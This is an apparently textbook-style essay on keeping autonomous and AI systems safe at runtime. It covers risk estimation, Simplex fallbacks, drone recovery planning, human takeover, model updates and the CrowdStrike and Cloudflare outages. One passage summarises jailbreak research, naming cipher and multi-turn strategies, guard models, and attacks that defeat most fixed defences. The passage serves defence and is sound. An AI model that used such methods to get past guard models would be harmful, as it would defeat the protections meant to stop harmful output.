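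When Wasif and colleagues removed the time-to-collision cue, the share of successful trips fell from 85% to 67%. Removing the sensor-shift cue reduced it only to 83%, but these results reflect ordinary driving, and the cue is meant to detect attacks. In a second simulator, CARLA, RAIL completed slightly more trips than HAIM (41% compared with 38%) but had more safety violations (12.4 compared with 11.3).

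### When nobody knows the probabilities

The decision rule needs a probability of harm, but crashes are too rare to give one for each moment of driving. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) could extract only 180 crash and near-crash sequences from a study that recorded about two million miles of driving in 100 instrumented cars. They therefore trained a model to judge which of two moments is more dangerous. For example, a moment just before a near-crash is ranked as more dangerous than one a few seconds earlier, and a small gap as more dangerous than a larger one in otherwise identical traffic.

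When at least 90% of its warnings were correct, this model gave an average of 4.32 seconds' notice, compared with 2.94 to 3.49 seconds for four existing measures. But more than half of the sequences in the data were dangerous. With that proportion, 90% precision means a warning is only about six times as likely in a dangerous sequence as in a safe one. If one sequence in 10,000 were dangerous, fewer than one warning in 1,000 would be correct. A ranking can show which moments deserve attention first, but deciding whether a stop is worth the disruption also requires the actual probability of danger.

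Leading indicators, which are measurements that change before harm occurs, can help to estimate the current risk. Examples include near-misses, hard braking and, on a trading desk, a rising share of rejected orders. Near-misses are much more common than crashes, so they provide more data. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies extreme-value models to sensor data from Waymo's cars. These models use the most severe recorded events to estimate how often even more severe ones will occur.

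*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that near-miss measures rank severity well but are unreliable for estimating absolute risk, because many encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to collision end safely. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) cites a study that put the high-risk threshold at 1.15 seconds, but warns that such values depend on the site. An operator that moves to a new city should check how near-misses there relate to harm before it reuses its old threshold.

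### Scores that look more exact than they are

A risk estimate that looks precise can rest on very little data for some conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on street images and found that it detected 65.3% of the 24,650 people in them. Only 22 of those people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, and the detector found 5 of them.

CUBICS keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions and records how much of it rests on evidence. For those 22 people, it estimates a detection rate of 25%, which ranges from 22% with a very pessimistic prior assumption to 28% with a very optimistic one. In clear daylight, with 4,242 people, the prior assumption has almost no effect. When the conditions are uncertain, CUBICS divides the evidence between the possibilities. If it gives fog a probability of 80%, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog and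 0.2 of a miss in other conditions.

A cautious engineer would use a conservative bound instead of the best estimate. With 5 of 22 people detected, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the detection rate is about 9%. Even that may be too high, because several people can appear in one image and the same glare or blur may hide them all. For a hazard that has never occurred in 30,000 comparable moments, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 1 in 10,000, which is a better prior than zero. Conservative bounds cause more unnecessary stops, so collecting more data on foggy mornings may help more than a larger margin.

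Engineers can check risk estimates by their calibration. If a system reports a 2% risk on 1,000 occasions, harm should follow on about 20 of them. Checking a reported risk of 0.1% with the same relative accuracy takes about 20,000 occasions. Successful interventions make this harder, because when a car stops, engineers may never learn whether it would have crashed. They can recover part of this missing information with simulations, or by running a new component in shadow mode, where they record its outputs without letting them control the car.

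### Small warnings that add up

Weak warnings can add up in a risk estimate, as they do in CUSUM. Suppose the prior probability of danger is 1 in 10,000, and a warning sign is three times as likely when danger is present as when it is absent. One such sign raises the probability to 0.03%, two independent signs raise it to 0.09%, and three raise it to 0.27%, which is above the 0.1% threshold and justifies a stop.

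Small risks can also add up without a new warning. If the chance of a serious crash is 0.05% in every minute, a rule that considers only the next minute never stops the car, but over an hour the chance reaches about 3%. Stopping avoids the risk of the whole remaining trip, so the rule should weigh the drawbacks of stopping against that total risk. The car might then continue to the next safe exit and end the trip there.

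Warnings that share a cause, such as one dirty lens, are not independent evidence, and neither are correlated camera frames. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that risk estimates can be inaccurate when several probabilities depend on a common variable. The exact remedy is to include the lens as a node in the Bayesian network. A simpler remedy is to group the signals that share a component and count only the strongest in each group, but this discards some real evidence.

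## Designing a response that takes effect in time

A correct alarm doesn't help if the system can no longer respond. A drone that detects a fire on its landing pad can divert to a field only if it still has enough height and battery to get there. Engineers therefore have to plan the response before the alarm. In normal operation, the system should stay in states from which a safe response will remain possible for as long as detection and decision may take.

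### A trusted fallback behind an untrusted controller

The basic design is the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They wanted to upgrade factory software without halting production. The usual safeguard was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority, but this didn't help with upgrades because changing a minority of the copies had no effect and a bug in the majority brought down the whole system. Simplex instead lets controllers give different outputs as long as each meets the safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare this to an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin, which keep passengers alive in different ways.

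A Simplex system has three parts. The main controller, which may be a neural network, does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. The fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module checks each command from the main controller and switches to the fallback if the command could lead to danger.

Runtime assurance refers to architectures in which a trusted checker can override an untrusted main controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the safety proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof. They don't regard this as a reason to accept a main controller that nobody trusts. A bad one would keep triggering the override and leave the system on its fallback most of the time.

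*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the proof depends on the fallback and the decision module running in every control cycle. If an operating system crash stops either one, the guarantee no longer holds. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts both on a separate chip from the main controller. However, a separate chip doesn't protect against errors from a shared camera.

### Switching early enough

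A car can be in an inevitable collision state before it has broken any safety rule, so a decision module that waited for a broken rule would switch too late.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. Whether a state is recoverable depends on the fallback. For example, if a car can avoid an obstacle only by swerving but its fallback can only brake, the state is not recoverable.

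The switch has to come before the car reaches the edge of the recoverable region, because the main controller stays in charge until the next check. A common technique is to shrink the region by the furthest the system could move in one time step. The braking car from the earlier example needs 27 metres to stop from 18 m/s. If 0.3 seconds can pass between the last check and the brakes taking effect, the car would cover another 5.4 metres at constant speed, and the switch would have to come at 32.4 metres. Because the main controller isn't trusted to hold a constant speed, the calculation must also allow for acceleration. If the car could be accelerating at 3 m/s², it would reach 18.9 m/s and cover 5.5 metres in that time, then need 29.8 metres to stop, so the decision module must switch at 35.3 metres.

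Larger margins make the fallback take over more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching conditions computed in advance take little computation to check but are too cautious when engineers can prove only a small region safe. The paper concerns systems with several candidate fallbacks, where one fallback may be able to recover from a state that another cannot handle.

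Engineers also need a rule for switching back to the main controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the main controller regains control once the system is safe and stable. If it regained control the moment the state became safe, a car might brake, accelerate towards the same obstacle and brake again. Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if it instead stays on the fallback until it meets a stated release condition. For the car, this condition might be five seconds of clear road.

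### Safety filters based on reachable states

A Simplex switch replaces the main controller's command completely. A safety filter can change it only as much as safety requires. If a network requests an acceleration of 3 m/s² and only 1 m/s² is safe, the filter passes on 1 m/s². In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, slightly simplified, it solves

$$u_{\text{act}}=\arg\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{des}}\|\quad\text{such that the next state lies in } C_S.$$

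Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the main controller's command before filtering, and $C_S$ is a safe set. From every state in $C_S$, at least one available command keeps the system in $C_S$, so the filter always has a safe command to choose.

Engineers can compute $C_S$ in advance, which makes the check fast, but for complicated systems the computation may be impractical or give a set much smaller than the true one. The alternative is to simulate the fallback from the state that the proposed command would produce. The filter accepts the command if the simulated path stays within all limits and ends somewhere the system can safely remain. A car's path can end with the car stopped in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its path might end in a circle it can keep flying, and a spacecraft's path might end in a safe orbit. Simulating further ahead makes more states usable, but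 the predictions become less accurate.

The simulation can even remove the need to verify the fallback beforehand. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), the fallback can be a neural network. The system accepts a new command only if it comes with a fallback plan that passes the check. Otherwise, it carries out the last plan that passed. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the architecture is safe, and in a case study it prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

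### Keeping several ways out open

Some anomalies take time to interpret. A drone can recognise within a fraction of a second that its landing site looks unusual, but working out whether this matters and where else to land may take a large language model several seconds. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, designed a system called AESOP around this delay. It has three components:

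- A *fast detector* converts a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with embeddings of normal scenes. It raises an alarm if nothing similar enough is on record.
- A *slow reasoner*, which is a language model, then judges whether the anomaly is dangerous. It chooses between carrying on and going to one of several recovery regions, such as a field or a car park.
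- A *planner* keeps paths to the recovery regions open until the reasoner has answered.

The planner repeatedly computes the normal route together with a path to each recovery region under consideration. It requires all the recovery paths to be identical for the first $K$ time steps, where $K$ is the longest time the reasoner may take. It also requires the normal route to begin with the same command as the recovery paths, so the next movement never rules them out. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part of the recovery paths, which usually slows it down, and it can still take any of them when the reasoner finishes.

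Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 drone flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. They gave the language model 1.5 seconds to choose a recovery region and counted a flight as successful if the drone reached that region.

| Planner | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after the reasoner answers | 15% |
| Keeps recovery paths open but ignores the reasoner's delay | 23% |
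| AESOP | 100% |

The drone in the middle row had recovery paths available when the alarm came, but it carried on as normal for 1.5 seconds, and by then the region the model chose was often out of reach. A fallback therefore has to remain available until the decision is made, which can be much later than the alarm.

AESOP's 100% result follows from its design. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen recovery region if the model of its motion is correct, the language model's answer arrives within $K$, and the drone can safely stay in each recovery region. The result does not show that the language model chooses well. In a separate written test about an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 82% and 28% for GPT-3.5.

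The 1.5 seconds was also optimistic. The fast detector and the object recognition that feeds it took about 0.05 seconds together on the drone's own hardware, but the language models ran in the cloud, where GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average to answer and GPT-4 took 18.9. For flights with a real drone, Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5, set $K$ to 4.3 seconds and kept the speed below 1 m/s. Newer models may answer faster, but the planner needs an upper limit on the response time for any model.

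A car on a road has much less room. At 18 m/s, it can stop in three seconds by braking at 6 m/s². If it sees a hazard late, it will have stopped or crashed before a reasoner with a 4.3-second limit has to answer. AESOP's approach suits distant hazards better. If the car sees an odd object 150 metres ahead, it can travel for 4.3 seconds without slowing and still have 73 metres left. In the survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) say more generally that slow planning and rapid corrections can coexist if their outputs remain consistent.

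The fast detector is a weak point because the reasoner never examines an anomaly that the detector misses. In driving simulations, the best version of the detector was right in 94% of cases when it received correct descriptions of the objects, but in at most 70% when the descriptions came from a real object-recognition model. Sinha and colleagues attribute this partly to simulated images that looked unlike the photographs used to train that model.

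### Preparing the fallback before the alarm

AESOP needs a list of recovery regions, which engineers usually write by hand. A listed region may be unsafe when the drone needs it, for example because a roof is on fire. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with FORTRESS, which looks for fallback locations during normal flight and stores them. Engineers still supply the general strategy, such as landing on an empty flat roof, and a model that interprets images picks out roofs that fit.

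Another model lists dangers that might occur in the area, such as "near human" or "high temperature". FORTRESS turns each phrase into an embedding and measures how close descriptions of known safe scenes come to it. This gives a threshold for each danger. After an alarm, the drone can quickly check the objects around a possible path against these thresholds without running a slow model. It may accept a path near a ladder but reject one near a person on a ladder.

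| When | Task | Average time on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | Find possible landing places | 5.8 s |
| | List possible dangers | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
| | Set the thresholds | 3.9 to 5.4 s |
| After the alarm | Check for danger | 0.011 s |
| | Plan a safe path | 1.28 s |

In simulation, FORTRESS found the drone a safe path to a roof in more than 90% of cases. A planner adapted from AESOP sent the drone close to a fire engine and a rooftop party, while a planner that kept away from every object often found no path. FORTRESS failed when every roof held something dangerous, so it still needs a last resort.

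The danger check was less dependable than its best results suggest. With one embedding model, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on dangerous scenes) was 97% on invented boat scenes but 73% on data from a real walking robot. With another model, it was 72% on the boat scenes and 90% on the robot data. An engineer would need examples of danger from the intended setting to choose between the models.

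Planning also delays the response. A drone can hover during a 1.28-second delay, but a car at 18 m/s travels 23 metres in that time. Ganai and colleagues acknowledge that FORTRESS handles only stationary goals, so it could not plan a merge into a lane of moving traffic.

### Choosing among responses

Most alarms don't justify the strongest response. To choose a response using the decision rule for risk, engineers need to know how quickly each one takes effect, what losses it causes and when it is itself dangerous.

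| Response | Speed | Cost | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 1.5 s from 18 to 15 m/s with gentle braking | A longer trip | Fast traffic is close behind |
| Narrow what is allowed | From the next command | Detours or lost business | The limit blocks the way out |
| Hold for review | Holding is immediate, review takes minutes or hours | Delay and staff time | Waiting causes harm |
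| Hand over to a person | Seconds for a driver, possibly minutes for remote staff | Attention and staff time | The person is too late or misreads the situation |
| Stop | 3 s from 18 m/s with hard braking | Lost service, blocked roads | The system is unsafe at rest |

Slowing down works well when evidence is weak because it disrupts little and leaves more time for every later decision. Restricting what the system may do, such as forbidding lane changes or capping order sizes, can backfire if the rule is too broad. A trading program barred from placing any orders cannot sell a losing position, so the limit should allow orders that reduce the position.

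Holding an action is useful when the delay does no harm, as with most payments, but not when a payment releases urgently needed medicine. Stopping can itself be dangerous, as in Wuhan, and so can what the system does next. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. A market halt injures nobody, but it still leaves traders holding positions they cannot sell.

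A system can also apply these responses in sequence. A car whose sensors disagree for no known reason might slow down, stop changing lanes, leave the road at the next exit and park. Each step gives it more time to find out whether the next is necessary.

### When the monitor does not answer

A monitor can crash, lose its connection or take too long. Engineers have to decide in advance whether the system then *fails open*, meaning the action goes ahead, or *fails closed*, meaning it doesn't. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) gives an example of failing closed for a related problem, a checker that answers but is too uncertain. A hospital's AI assistant drafts a reply to a patient about a possible side effect. If the checker is confident, it allows or blocks the reply. If its uncertainty is too high, or if staff have reviewed too few similar cases, the reply goes to a clinician.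 Malomgré and Simoens built a working demonstration but acknowledge that they don't yet have evidence for all the uses they propose.

Failing closed sometimes costs more than failing open. In the earlier fraud example, a missed fraud cost the bank $200 and a refused honest customer cost it $20. If the monitor times out for reasons unrelated to fraud, and one in 1,000 of the affected payments is fraudulent, allowing a payment costs 20 cents on average and refusing it costs almost $20. But if thieves learn to cause timeouts, one in five of these payments might be fraudulent. Allowing a payment would then cost $40 on average and refusing it $16. Refusing becomes cheaper when more than about one in 11 is fraudulent, so the bank should track the fraud rate among these payments separately. If the bank can hold a payment and run the check again, that may be better than either allowing or refusing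 it.

A moving car keeps moving when its next action is blocked, so it needs a default manoeuvre and a rule that starts it automatically. One method is to let the main controller's permission expire unless the monitor renews it. The expiry time must fit within the response deadline. If the monitor fails just as a hazard appears, the braking car must start the fallback within 0.7 seconds at 18 m/s and within 0.28 seconds at 20 m/s. With a longer expiry time, fewer brief interruptions would trigger the fallback, but after such a failure it would start too late to protect the car.

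Sinha and colleagues chose AESOP's 4.3-second limit because 95% of 500 test queries took less time. At that rate, one answer in 20 would be late. None was late in their flights, and they leave the response to a timeout for future work. That response should not depend on the component that has just failed. An engineer could choose a default region in advance, such as a holding zone where the drone hovers, since the planner already has a path to it.

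### Handing over to a person

A person who takes over is also part of the system, and responds with a delay, makes errors and can handle only a limited workload. Engineers have to measure all three before they rely on a handover.

The time people take to resume control varies widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over at about 113 km/h when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, long enough for a car at that speed to travel about 60 to 800 metres. People respond faster in emergencies. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), who combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, found an average of a little under three seconds. Drivers holding a phone or another device took longer. Even 1.9 seconds is nearly twice the braking car's entire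 response deadline at 18 m/s.

Sometimes the person doesn't respond at all. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who fainted during a hard turn in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and the instructor, flying another aircraft, radioed as the student's aircraft passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At the average speed of the fall, less than four seconds separated the first call from the last. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

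A person who takes over in time can still choose the wrong action. If people respond in time in 90% of cases and choose correctly in 95% of those, the handover works in about 86% of cases. The chance of choosing correctly may depend on the time available, because someone who has just looked up from a phone has to understand the scene before acting. Gao and colleagues note that reducing human interventions can save money but can also undermine safety when the robot needs help.

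Capacity matters most for remote assistance, in which a distant person advises a driverless vehicle that has asked for help. Suppose that 100 cars each ask once an hour and a request takes a minute on average. That is 100 minutes of work an hour, so two operators are the minimum. If requests arrive at random and their lengths vary widely, queueing theory gives these average waits:

| Operators | Average wait |
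|---|---|
| 2 | 2 min 16 s |
| 3 | 13 s |
| 4 | 3 s |

Four operators can be too few when many cars need help for the same reason. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and all 100 cars request help at once, four operators need about 25 minutes to answer them. Before relying on remote assistance, the company running the cars therefore has to make sure that every car can wait that long somewhere safe.

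## Updating a model while it is in service

A fallback can get a system through one incident, but the weakness behind it remains until someone changes the system. A faster change prevents more repeats but leaves less time to check whether the change is safe. Operators therefore often contain the hazard with a quick restriction, then remove it with a slower repair.

| Update | Rough time to take effect | Evidence needed | What engineers can check first |
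|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the operating domain | Minutes | A credible suspicion | Whether systems already outside the new limit can leave safely |
| Change a rule or threshold | Minutes to hours | Some confirmed cases and plenty of normal records | What the rule would have done to past records |
| Add a filter for a new attack | Hours | One or a few examples | Results on variants of the attack and on harmless inputs |
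| Adapt the model to its input stream | A fraction of a second per step, after long preparation | Unlabelled inputs | Results on recorded streams, including long and mild ones |
| Retrain and redeploy | Days to weeks | Many labelled examples | Everything engineers tested before the first release |

### Restrictions and rules

An operator can restrict the operating domain by editing the list of permitted roads, weather or transactions. The model stays the same, so nobody has to retest how it drives. A company that suspects its cars misjudge closed freeway lanes can take them off freeways before anyone knows the cause. It should first check what happens to cars already on a freeway, which need to reach an exit instead of stopping in a lane. It should also check where the cars will drive instead, because they may spend more time on streets with pedestrians.

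Engineers can test a new rule or threshold by replaying past records. Suppose thieves have started sending $900 transfers to newly added recipients, and a bank wants to hold every transfer above $500 to a recipient added that day. On last month's records, the rule would have held 60 frauds and 4,000 honest payments. Checking all 4,060 at $5 each would have cost $20,300 and saved up to $54,000. The replay can't show how thieves will react to the rule, and they may switch to $490 transfers to avoid it.

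### Filters for newly seen attacks

The first evidence of a new attack may be a single example. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much protection one example can give against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to provide harmful information it was trained to withhold. They tested six jailbreak strategies, such as writing the request in a cipher or leading up to it over several turns, on three language models. Each model was behind a guard, a separate model that reads every prompt and blocks suspected attacks.

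The defenders saw one or a few successful examples of each attack strategy. Another language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, each in the style of the example but with a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues used these imitations, together with harmless prompts, to update the defence in five ways. They then attacked again with the same strategies and with variants the defenders had not seen, such as Morse code in place of a Caesar cipher.

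Training the guard further on the imitations worked best. After one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of the original strategies by 99.6% and of the variants by 93.6%. Text patterns that matched the attack also worked well against the original strategies, but much less well against the variants. About 1.3% of attacks got past the guard when it was retrained with all 1,000 imitations per strategy, compared with 12% when it was retrained without any. The retrained guard refused hardly any more harmless prompts than before, although Peng and colleagues suspect this is partly because its new training data included prompts from the collection used for the test.

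The method depends on somebody noticing that an attack has succeeded, so it doesn't protect the first victims. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend it where each failure does little damage, and consider it inadequate alone where one harmful answer could cause a disaster. They also warn that attackers who know about the method may design attacks around it. This concern is serious because in later work, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published fixed defences, and against most of them the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The study suggests that operators will have to keep renewing their filters, though it doesn't show that rapid updating fails.

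### Adapting to each input stream

Test-time adaptation changes the model automatically as inputs arrive, without labels. Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale internal values using an average and a spread stored during training. In fog, for example, the stored average and spread no longer match the values inside the network, so the simplest form of adaptation recomputes them from the current batch of images.

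A method called TENT also adjusts the scale and shift that each of these layers applies afterwards. It chooses the adjustment that lowers the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is low when the model is confident. If the model gives "lorry" 60% and "sky" 40%, the entropy is 0.67, and moving to 90% and 10% lowers it to 0.33. This happens even if the right answer is "sky". TENT therefore helps when most of the model's first guesses are right, and can entrench its errors when they are wrong.

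Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three adaptation methods on a classifier of small photographs, using 15 kinds of image damage at five strengths each. TENT raised average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. Under the strongest damage, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 81.4%. But each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly slight changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unadapted model was already right at least 90% of the time. A car may spend much of its time in such mild conditions, so a good benchmark average could hide a loss of accuracy in ordinary use.

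One of the three methods learned only from predictions that passed a confidence filter and differed enough from earlier ones. Making adaptation safer in this way can also prevent most of it. The method rejected so many predictions that its accuracy was, on average, within 0.09 points of the accuracy from only recomputing the averages.

Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse over 256 batches. Longer runs are riskier because the model keeps learning from its own mistakes. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) describes models that eventually assign every input to the same class, and reports that normalisation also works less well when one batch mixes several kinds of damage. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) ran models on long streams in which one kind of damage gradually replaced another. The table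 shows the accuracy of one type of network on their easiest and hardest streams. CMF and ROID are adaptation methods.

| Version of the model | Easy stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.9% | 14.8% |
| CMF | 61.5% | 1.8% |
| ROID | 60.9% | 14.3% |
| ROID, full reset at fixed intervals | 60.6% | 25.7% |
| ROID, partial reset when collapse threatens | 61.5% | 28.1% |

Lim and colleagues propose the design in the last row. It tracks how far the model's predictions concentrate on a few classes. When the concentration rises above its running average, the system restores the layers nearest the output to their original values, and it restores more layers if the excess is larger. A full reset also removes the errors, but discards everything useful the model has learned about current conditions.

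Adaptation also takes time that a real-time system may not have. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) fed damaged images to a network in batches of 64, with a new batch every 40 milliseconds. CMF was the most accurate method when it had unlimited time, but it needed 160 milliseconds per batch and so processed only a quarter of the batches. It was correct on 11.5% of all images, compared with 18.2% for the unadapted model. Recomputing the averages took 41 milliseconds per batch and reached 30.8%.

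In another test, Sreeram and colleagues allowed one second of extra computation for adaptation and then froze the model. Five of the six methods that retrain weights fell to 0.1% accuracy, because their new averages were based on too few images. The system therefore needs to keep a copy of the original model to return to, since halting adaptation is not a safe fallback. Adaptation also creates a testing problem across a fleet, because each car soon runs its own untested version of the model.

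### Late labels and forgotten skills

Retraining can repair more than the other updates, but it requires correct answers to train on. Naveed and colleagues note that these are often unavailable while a system runs, so operators use changes in the inputs and predictions instead. Such signals can show that something has changed, but a new model can't learn from them, for example, which payments were fraudulent.

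Labels that arrive late can do more harm than missing labels. Suppose a bank suffers 1,000 frauds in March, and customers have reported only 400 of them by the time it retrains its model in early April. If the bank treats every unreported payment as honest, it trains the new model on 600 frauds labelled as normal. Detection of the newest kind of fraud will suffer most, because victims have had the least time to notice it. The bank can wait for more reports, leave recent undisputed payments out of the training data, or pay investigators to check a random sample. An attacker who can influence the new data may also poison it.

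Training on new examples can also erase old skills, because the same weights serve both. Engineers can reduce this forgetting by mixing old examples into the new data. When the old data is no longer available, they can penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks:

$$\text{loss}=\text{loss on new data}+\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old skills depend on it, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the weights in place. Lim and colleagues use a version of this penalty to recover knowledge after a reset. If $\lambda$ is too large, the model can't learn the new task.

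An overall score can hide forgetting. If snow makes up 1% of the test images, and an update raises accuracy by one point in all other conditions but cuts it from 90% to 50% in snow, the average still rises by about 0.6 points. The team has to compare the old and new models in each condition, and block the release if the new model does worse in a critical one.

### When the update causes the outage

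CrowdStrike sells security software that combines AI models with rules for recognising attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent a new set of rules to customers' Windows computers, and the computers crashed. Fortune (2024) reported that the outage grounded flights, took television broadcasters off the air and disrupted banks and hospitals. Microsoft put the number of affected devices at about 8.5 million, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

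CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition of the rules, which listed 21 input fields, and the software on the computers, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value in field 21, so the software never had to read it. One of the July rules required a particular value there, so the software tried to read a field that did not exist. Because the software ran deep inside Windows, this error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike had checked the rules with an automatic validator, but the validator was also built for 21 fields.

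CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, starting with its own computers, but it did not stage these rules because attackers change their methods quickly and it wanted to deliver the rules just as fast. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that it withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received the file, but those that crashed every time they started could not simply download the correction. It took ten days for about 99% of the usual number of computers to come back online.

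In November 2025 a routine update to a machine-learning model's inputs caused a similar failure at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. The model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. Every five minutes, a database query rebuilt the file that lists the features the model uses, and Cloudflare sent the file to its entire network. A change in database permissions made the query return duplicates, which increased the list from its usual 60 or so features to more than the software's limit of 200. The software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

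The post-mortem from Cloudflare (2025) gives an unusually clear timeline of detection and intervention. Errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later, at 11:31. A partial workaround reduced the damage at 13:05, but the corrected file did not go out until 14:30, about three hours after detection.

Cloudflare spent much of that time on the wrong diagnosis. Its engineers were still rolling out the permissions change across the database, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network recovered and then failed again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down, by coincidence. Rolling out the database change gradually gave no protection, because every file built from the database still went to the whole network at once.

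Part of the network ran older software, which didn't crash, but the model there gave every request a score of zero. As a result, customers who blocked bots turned away real visitors. A monitor that counted only crashes would not have detected this failure.

### Safeguards for an update

*Input validation* means checking an update's size, format and values before any live system uses it. Both companies trusted files that their own systems had produced. CrowdStrike's case shows that a validator can share the mistake it is supposed to catch, so the team should load each update into the software that customers run. If a system can't read a new file, it should keep using the last good one, a policy Cloudflare (2026) has adopted. If no good file is available, its bot detector now lets traffic through without the usual score.

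In *shadow running*, the new version receives live inputs but controls nothing, so engineers can study where its outputs differ from the old version's. The new version should run as a separate process, because a crash could otherwise stop the working system too. Shadow running is less informative for a car than for a fraud model. If the new version would have braked and the old one did not, engineers can't tell from the recording how the driver behind would have reacted.

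*Staged rollout* limits the damage from whatever these checks miss. If CrowdStrike had first sent its rules to 1% of the machines that crashed and waited for results, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The first group must resemble the rest, and each stage must last longer than it takes to detect a problem. A crash shows up within minutes, but a fraud model's failure to catch a new scam may go unnoticed until customers complain weeks later.

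Staging also leaves the systems still waiting for the update exposed to the old problem for longer, which matters most when the update responds to an attack. In December 2025, Cloudflare rushed out a change related to a newly discovered software vulnerability and caused a second outage, which affected 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare has since decided it rarely needs to change its whole network almost instantly, and it now rolls out most internal configuration changes in stages. When waiting is dangerous, an operator can restrict the operating domain of every system at once and stage the repair.

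*Rollback* returns the system to the previous version. The operator has to save the model, its settings and the monitor's thresholds together, since each may work only with the others. Restoring the files may not be enough if the update has also changed or deleted data. In *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, Tuber and Trumic describe a clean-up program, part of Cloudflare's effort to make changes safer, that should have removed a few customers' internet addresses but began removing all of them. Because it worked gradually, it had withdrawn only 25% of the customer address blocks when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. Restoring the last blocks took over four more hours because the program had also deleted some of their settings.

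Rollback tools must also keep working when the main system fails. During the 2025 outages, Cloudflare's own security systems blocked engineers from using tools they needed. The company has since built backup access for 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff.

### How much clean running shows that a fix works

Once a repair is out, the absence of new incidents is weak evidence at first. Suppose a failure has probability $p$ in each independent exposure. The chance of seeing none in $n$ exposures is

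$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}.$$

If exposures are independent and each fails with a small probability $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ exposures is about $e^{-np}$, which falls to 5% when $np=\ln 20\approx 3$. With no failures in $n$ exposures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about $3/n$. One failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

In a made-up example, driverless cars meet a badly towed vehicle once in 10,000 trips and the old software hits one in 20 of them, which is one collision in 200,000 trips. After the repair, the fleet completes 100,000 trips without such a collision. The 95% upper confidence bound on the new collision rate is then about 3 in 100,000 trips, six times the old rate. Even the unrepaired software would have had a 61% chance of completing those trips without such a collision.

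The fleet needs 600,000 clean trips to show that the new rate is below the old one. Waymo's California fleet would complete them in about 12 days at its September 2026 pace, but would need more than three years if only 1% of the fleet had the new software. A staged rollout can therefore reveal a serious new fault quickly but can't confirm that a rare one has gone.

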